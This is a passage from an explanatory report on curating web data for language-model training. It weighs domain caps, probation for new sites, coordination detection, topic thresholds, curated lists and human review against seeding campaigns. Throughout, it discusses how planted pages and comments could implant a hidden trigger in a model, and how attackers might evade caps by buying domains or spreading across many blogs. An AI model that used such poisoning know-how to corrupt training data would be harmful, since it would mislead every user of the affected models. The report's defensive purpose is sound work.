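These thresholds follow the same rule as the 4.8% threshold for websites, but with the weights of the two errors reversed. Deleting mail required such high accuracy that *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* found a filter unviable for that purpose despite its high recall and precision. In the dataset from *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, for example, wrongly deleting one legitimate message would have been worse than letting all 481 spam messages through, because that one error counted as much as letting 999 spam messages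 through.

Excluding a website is like deleting an email, because the owner usually gets no notice and has no way to resend the site. That is a reason to tolerate fewer wrongful exclusions. But seeded text might affect every user of a model, while a person can delete a spam message in a second, which is a reason to tolerate more. Email users can also find a missing message in the spam folder and report the mistake. Curators get no such reports, so a false positive rate that was low at launch could rise for years before anyone noticed.

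#### China's limit for data sources

China has a numerical limit that applies directly to training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), took effect in November 2025. Under this standard, developers should sample each source before and after collecting from it. They should not use the source if more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, in the words of the English translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). A source can be a single domain, a data supplier or an open dataset.

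The Chinese standard's 5% is close to the 4.8% threshold only by coincidence. The 5% is a share of the content within a source, while the 4.8% is the chance that a whole site is seeded. An honest forum fails the Chinese rule if 6% of its pages contain prohibited material. Under the 4.8% rule, a site fails if it has a 6% chance of being part of a campaign, even if nobody has found anything wrong with its pages.

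A percentage limit is also harsher on small sites than it looks. One bad page disqualifies any site with fewer than 20 pages, because it is more than 5% of the content. A site with 10,000 pages can have 500 bad ones and still pass, which is twice as many documents as the hidden trigger needed. The standard reduces the danger from these bad pages by also requiring developers to filter all the data they collect. In its suggested assessment, people then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

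Sampling adds further error, because the rule sets no minimum sample size for each source. Suppose 3% of a large site's pages are bad, so it should pass. If the developer checks 20 pages, the site has about a 12% chance of failing. With 200 pages, the chance falls to about 4%.

The standard's definition of bad content also differs from seeding. Its 29 categories include false and harmful information, but also damage to the country's image and intellectual property infringement. An independent site that accurately reports a government scandal could fail the standard, and that result might be intended rather than an error. CSET says in its introduction that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are.

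Two parts of the approach would still be useful to a curator elsewhere. Developers must examine what a source publishes, so a new or little-visited site can qualify on its merits. They must also use more than one source for each language, which makes them somewhat less dependent on a single publisher, although two state-run outlets would satisfy the rule.

The standard sets no limit on how many acceptable sources a developer may wrongly exclude, but its suggested assessment does limit how often a chatbot may wrongly refuse to answer. Testers ask at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. A curator could write an equivalent rule for websites by taking a random sample of confirmed honest sites and limiting the share that may be excluded.

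## Ways to keep more honest sites

Instead of giving every small, new or little-visited site the same low weight, a curator can limit how much each source contributes, wait before fully trusting a site, or look for better evidence before acting against one. Researchers have tested some of these methods much more than others.

| Measure | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Cap on each domain or owner | Ways to link sites to owners, but apparently not caps as a defense |
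| Probation for new sites | Apparently nothing |
| Requiring evidence of coordination | Ways to find coordinated accounts and news sites, but not their use in filtering a corpus |
| Thresholds by topic or language | Models trained on the selected text, and whether pages with planted comments pass |
| Reserved share for chosen sites | Crawling from chosen sites, but not the reserved share |
| Human review and appeal | Apparently nothing for this purpose |

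### Capping what one source can supply

A cap limits how many pages or tokens a corpus takes from one source, so it doesn't affect small sites. In the 200-billion-token corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, a cap of 1,000 documents per domain would affect about 18,500 domains and leave 14.7 million unchanged. Large honest sites would lose pages, though. The local history society from the first section would lose 7,000 of its 8,000 pages of parish records.

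Curators should cap the number of tokens from each site as well as the number of pages. In the HTML part of *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web text, one host supplies 9.3% of the tokens from 0.09% of the documents, so a cap on documents might barely affect that host. The corpus records each page's host so that users can apply their own caps.

The curator also has to decide what counts as one source. Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr are among the top domains in the RefinedWeb corpus (*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, 2023). A per-domain cap would make all the blogs on each platform share one allowance. A per-host cap would give each blog its own allowance, but a campaign could then get a thousand allowances by opening a thousand free blogs.

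#### Many domains, one owner

Suppose a campaign publishes 10,000 pages, and the cap is 100 pages.

| Domains the campaign uses | Pages left with a cap per domain | Pages left with a cap per owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

With a per-domain cap, three domains are enough to exceed the 250 documents that the hidden trigger needed. If an attacker had 150 sites, roughly the size of the Pravda network, the curator could take no more than one page per domain to stay below 250. The same cap would limit every honest site to one page.

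A per-owner cap avoids this, but a crawl doesn't show who owns a site. Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for codes that tie a site to a Google advertising or analytics account (*Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration*, 2022). They tried to visit 962,000 of the most popular sites and found at least one code on 525,493 (55%). After discarding weak connections, they identified only about 11,000 sites in 2,369 groups, each of which seemed to have a single operator. Most of the codes came from a version of Google Analytics that Google has since shut down, so a new study might find fewer connections.

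Shared codes can also connect unrelated sites, because some advertising intermediaries put their own codes on thousands of publishers' sites. A careless curator would treat all those publishers as one owner. The researchers left these intermediaries out when forming their groups.

*Who Funds Misinformation?* (2022) applied a similar method to news and found codes on 385 fake news sites and 1,025 real ones. Fake sites that earn money from advertising have a reason to carry such codes. People running a campaign aimed at language models don't need advertising, and can use separate accounts if they want it.

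Even with perfect ownership data, Patch's 11,000 local domains would have to share an allowance of 100 pages, less than one page for every hundred domains. A curator could give an owner a larger allowance for each place where the owner can show it employs a reporter, but someone would have to check that evidence.

Neither kind of cap stops comments planted on other people's sites, because each comment could be on a different site with a different owner. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempts on crawled pages would reach the corpus, so a campaign would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents.

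### Putting new sites on probation

Under probation, a new site starts with a low weight that rises with age. One simple version, for a site younger than T months, is:

weight = f + (1 − f) × age / T

Here f is the starting weight. If f is 0.25 and T is 24 months, a site has a weight of 0.44 after six months, 0.63 after a year and 1 after two years. A two-year minimum age would give it a weight of 0 until it was two years old.

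Suppose a curator gives new sites a quarter of the normal weight, and a start-up news site publishes 40 stories about a flood in its first month. If a developer trained a model soon afterward, only about 10 of the stories would enter the corpus, so the model would be trained on less information about the flood. A developer training a model two years later could use all 40, provided that the curator had kept the pages and recalculated their weights. If the curator instead fixed each page's weight on the day of the crawl, the early stories would keep the reduced weight permanently.

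A site that moves to a new domain, such as a newspaper that changes its name, should keep its old domain's age if the old address redirects to the new one. A site that has closed should also continue to gain age, because otherwise the site of a start-up that failed after six months would never finish its probation.

A starting weight of 0.25 would let in about 2,500 of 10,000 planted pages, so probation works better with a cap on pages per site. If the curator takes at most 20 pages from each site on probation, a campaign needs at least 13 new sites to place 250 pages. The people running it can still wait out the probation or, with enough money, buy old domains, so probation helps most if somebody uses the time to investigate.

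How the curator measures age also matters. Dodge and colleagues dated the sites in C4 by when the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of web pages, first indexed them. This works for domains without a public registration date, but the archive may not index an obscure site until years after it launches, which makes the site look newer than it is.

Graf and colleagues propose comparing snapshots of a page from different crawls to flag newly added comments. A curator could adapt this comparison to restart a site's probation when its content changes completely. This might catch some bought domains, but it would also put honest sites back on probation when they are rebuilt, as when a village club's new secretary redoes its website.

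### Requiring evidence of coordination

A curator could penalize a new site only when evidence such as copied text, a shared account code or matching publication times connects it to other suspicious sites. This would spare most independent sites, because they have no such connections.

Suppose the earlier pool of one million small new sites, 5,000 of them seeded, is tested for signs of coordination, and the test flags 60% of the seeded sites and 1% of the honest ones. Penalizing only the flagged sites would affect 3,000 seeded sites and 9,950 honest ones, or about 3.3 honest sites for each seeded one. Penalizing the whole pool would affect 199 honest sites for each seeded one. However, the test would miss the other 2,000 seeded sites.

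The real rates are unknown, and some signs of coordination are weak. *The Rise and Fall of Fake News sites* (2021) compared when fake news sites were online and what they published. One pair matched because both sites were online in each of 12 quarters, as any two stable websites would be. The researchers propose selecting sites for further examination, and blocking them if necessary, when both their uptime and their content closely match.

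Shared content is more informative, but honest sites share text too. Local newspapers carry the same news agency stories, and branches of a charity may post the same announcement, so the curator should look for copying that has no ordinary explanation.

Language models make copying easy to hide. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of influence operations on the messaging service Telegram, points out that every message in a campaign can now be a different paraphrase or translation. A test that matches text would catch a careless network but miss one that rewrites each article. Comparing meaning instead of wording might catch more, but it could also flag the many honest sites that report the same event and reach the same conclusion.

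### Comparing pages with similar pages

Curators can set a separate quality threshold for each topic or language and compare a page only with others of its kind. Dolma 3, Olmo 3's corpus, uses this approach for 24 topics and splits the pages in each into 20 equal tiers by quality score.

The curators then decided how often to repeat each tier. *Olmo 3* gives the formula for a page at rank x, where 0 is the worst page in the topic and 1 is the best:

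copies = C × (x − 0.4)ᵖ × e^(λ(x − 0.4)), or 0 if x is below 0.4

For each topic, software searches for values of C, p and λ that produce the amount of text the curators want without copying the top tier more than seven times. If a topic has 200 billion tokens and the curators want 100 billion, the average number of copies must be 0.5.

A local history page therefore doesn't have to score as well as a software tutorial, and the formula doesn't use its site's size, age or traffic. But this protects the page only if its topic label is right. The classifier correctly labeled about 76% of all test pages and only 57% of those about history and geography. The other 43% would be compared with pages on the wrong topic.

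The curators also chose each topic's share of the data, based on the results of training many small models on different mixtures. This greatly increased the amount of text about science and software. A history page could do well within its topic while history as a whole received a smaller share.

#### Evidence from trained models

Olmo 3 compares its repetition curve with flat cutoffs that kept the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of pages, using 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens each. The curve gave the lowest error on general questions, mathematics and code. On code, its error was 0.719 bits per byte, compared with 0.880 for the best flat cutoff. The flat cutoffs seem to have used the same topic tiers, so this result supports graduated repetition more than it supports topic thresholds.

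Wettig and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They chose a mixture of topics and formats, then applied a quality filter separately within each group. The average test score rose from 54.2 to 56.2 with the FineWeb-Edu filter and from 55.1 to 56.1 with the DCLM filter. They had optimized the mixture for two of the nine tests, so part of the gain came from choosing useful subjects, but varying the threshold between groups didn't make the models worse.

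Topic thresholds do little against fluent planted text. When Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments, 47% of the pages that reached Dolma 3's quality stage passed it. One page, with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, scored about 0.003, roughly 300 times the threshold for its topic, education and jobs.

#### One threshold or two

Suppose a quality classifier was trained mainly on pages in a large language and gives lower scores to pages in a small one. The small language has 10,000 pages. 100 of the pages are planted, and all 100 score above 0.5.

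| | One threshold of 0.5 | Top 40% within each language |
|---|---|---|
| Pages kept in the large language, out of 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Honest pages kept in the small language | 400 | 3,900 |
| Planted pages kept in the small language | 100 | 100 |
| Planted share of the small language | 20% | 2.5% |

Using a separate cutoff for each language keeps almost ten times as many honest pages as a single threshold, so planted text makes up a smaller share of what is kept. But if the 100 planted pages scored between the two languages' cutoffs, the separate cutoffs would let them all in, while the single threshold would remove them all.

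Messmer and colleagues used separate classifiers for 20 languages and set each threshold by the percentage of documents they wanted to keep. The better test results described earlier therefore came from a method much like the second policy, although nobody tested its security by planting text.

A curator could also compare a site's traffic only with other sites in the same language. A site that ranks 900,000th in the world might be among the most read in Icelandic. The same approach could work for regions, but it requires a reliable way to tell where a site's authors live, and no published study appears to have tested it.

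### Reserving space for sites that people choose

A curator could reserve part of a corpus for small sites that appear on lists compiled by people, such as directories of personal websites or lists kept by community archives and language associations. This would protect honest sites that score badly on every automatic signal, as long as somebody has listed them.

The listed sites would take up very little of the training data. A list of 10,000 sites, with 50 pages each and 1,000 tokens per page, would contain 500 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the roughly 6 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers think valuable sources that are too small to affect pretraining are better saved for midtraining, a shorter stage on carefully selected text. The same list would make up 0.5% of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining stage.

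Small sources can matter more than their size suggests. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a Pashto corpus in which PDF books make up 0.6% of the documents but contribute 35% of the vocabulary. The paper also reports retraining a model with one group of sources left out at a time. Removing Wikipedia, 0.7% of the documents, cut the model's score for recognizing names from about 20% to 10.3%. Books and Wikipedia aren't small websites, so a reserve for small sites still needs its own test.

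The curator may have to fetch pages separately, because Common Crawl can miss them. *Data Scout* (2026) describes a crawler that starts from chosen sites. Of 1,000 addresses sampled from its collection, 63.2% were absent from every Common Crawl archive. When the crawler was allowed to visit other parts of a chosen site's domain, it spent about 30% of its budget there. The list of chosen sites should therefore name exact hosts, such as a university's folklore archive rather than the whole university.

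#### Who chooses the list

The people who choose the sites gain some control over what a model learns. A volunteer could add friends' sites or accept payment, and an official cultural association could leave out a minority's dissidents. A list may also favor people who already know its editors. Even an honestly made list can become unreliable if a site closes and a campaign buys its domain.

Using several independent lists limits the damage a campaign can do by capturing one. If ten groups each control a tenth of the 500,000 reserved pages in the example, a campaign that captures one group gets up to 50,000 pages, which is still 200 times what the hidden trigger needed. Each site should therefore also have a low page cap, and reviewers should compare its current pages with those the editors approved.

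Publishing the lists shows attackers which domains to buy, but it still seems better than keeping them secret, which would make bias and favoritism nearly impossible for outsiders to detect. The curator should also ask the owners of listed sites for permission, because a librarian who recommends a site can't consent on the owner's behalf.

### Human review and appeals

Human review is most useful when the automatic evidence is unclear. A reviewer would read a sample of a site's pages, check other sources for evidence that the people and organizations it names exist, and decide whether to keep the site. Ostendorff studied how well a small sample predicts the quality of a host's other pages, but cautions that the results don't show that three pages are enough for any host. Reviewers should choose pages at random, because a campaign could easily put three excellent articles where they are likely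 to look.

The table gives a rough cost for 1,000 borderline sites, assuming reviewers cost $30 an hour. The times and numbers of appeals are also assumptions.

| Step | Sites | Minutes per site | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 1,000 | 10 | $5,000 |
| Second opinion before exclusion | 300 | 10 | $1,500 |
| Appeal | 50 | 40 | $1,000 |
| Total | | | $7,500 |

At $7.50 per site, reviewing a million sites would cost $7.5 million. The earlier detector, with a 5% false positive rate, would flag 54,250 of them, and reviewing only those would cost about $407,000. Reviewers for small languages might be harder to find and cost more.

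Review can make the defense worse if reviewers are too trusting. Suppose they clear 90% of the 49,750 honest sites that the detector flagged, but also 20% of the 4,500 seeded ones. They keep 44,775 honest sites and let in 900 seeded ones, a ratio of about 50 to 1. Even if review were free, it would help only if letting in a seeded site did less than about 50 times as much harm as excluding an honest one.

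An appeal is useful only if owners can find out that their sites were downweighted. A curator could offer a page where anyone can enter a domain and see its weight, the reason for any reduction, and how to contest it. A successful appeal would affect the next model, since the curator can't add a site to a model that has finished training.

Most site owners would never check, and those who did would probably have more time and technical knowledge than the rest, so librarians and community groups should be able to appeal on their behalf. Attackers would appeal too, and could use the stated reasons to improve their sites. A little evidence suggests that such feedback may not help them much. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using results from Dolma 3's filters, the comments' survival did not significantly improve. But those filters evaluate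 text, and an attacker who learns that a site needs two more links can buy them.

### A release checklist

Before releasing a corpus, the curator should publish the results of four checks and decide in advance which results would lead them to withdraw the penalty. The limits below are examples for a curator who considers a seeded site 20 times as harmful as losing an honest one.

| Check | What to publish | Withdraw the penalty if |
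|---|---|---|
| Removal rates | The share of sites and tokens the penalty removes, by site size, age, language and community | It removes more than 10% of the confirmed honest sites in any group |
| Sample of removed sites and pages | Reviewers' verdicts on a random sample, and whether the same information survives elsewhere | Reviewers find more than 20 honest sites for each seeded one |
| Comparison model | Scores with and without the penalty, including questions based on removed pages | Knowledge falls by more than a limit set in advance |
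| Simulated seeding | The number of planted documents that survive with and without the penalty | The penalty stops few documents that other filters would have missed |

For the first check, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) provides a simple method, counting both the documents and the tokens from each domain. The curator can do this before and after the penalty and group the results. The audit sizes in "How to choose a tolerable error rate" apply to each group separately.

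If reviewers read 500 removed sites and find five seeded ones, the penalty has removed 99 honest sites for each seeded one, and the curator should withdraw it. Reviewers should also examine individual pages, since a site can contain both honest articles and planted comments.

The comparison model should differ only in which sites it learned from, as in the experiments by Badoni and colleagues. Messmer and colleagues report that training a model with 1 billion parameters on 119 billion tokens took about 1,100 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. Three runs with the penalty and three without would take about 6,600 hours and cost about $20,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The curator could also leave out small, new and low-traffic sites in separate runs, as *PashtoCorp* did with its sources, to find out which exclusion does the most damage.

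For the last check, the curator can use Graf and colleagues' method of inserting test documents into saved copies of pages, which avoids publishing falsehoods on the real web. The test should cover new domains, established sites and comment sections, because a penalty may work only on new domains. If the curator withdraws the penalty, the excluded sites can return in the next corpus, but any model already trained without them will still lack their content.
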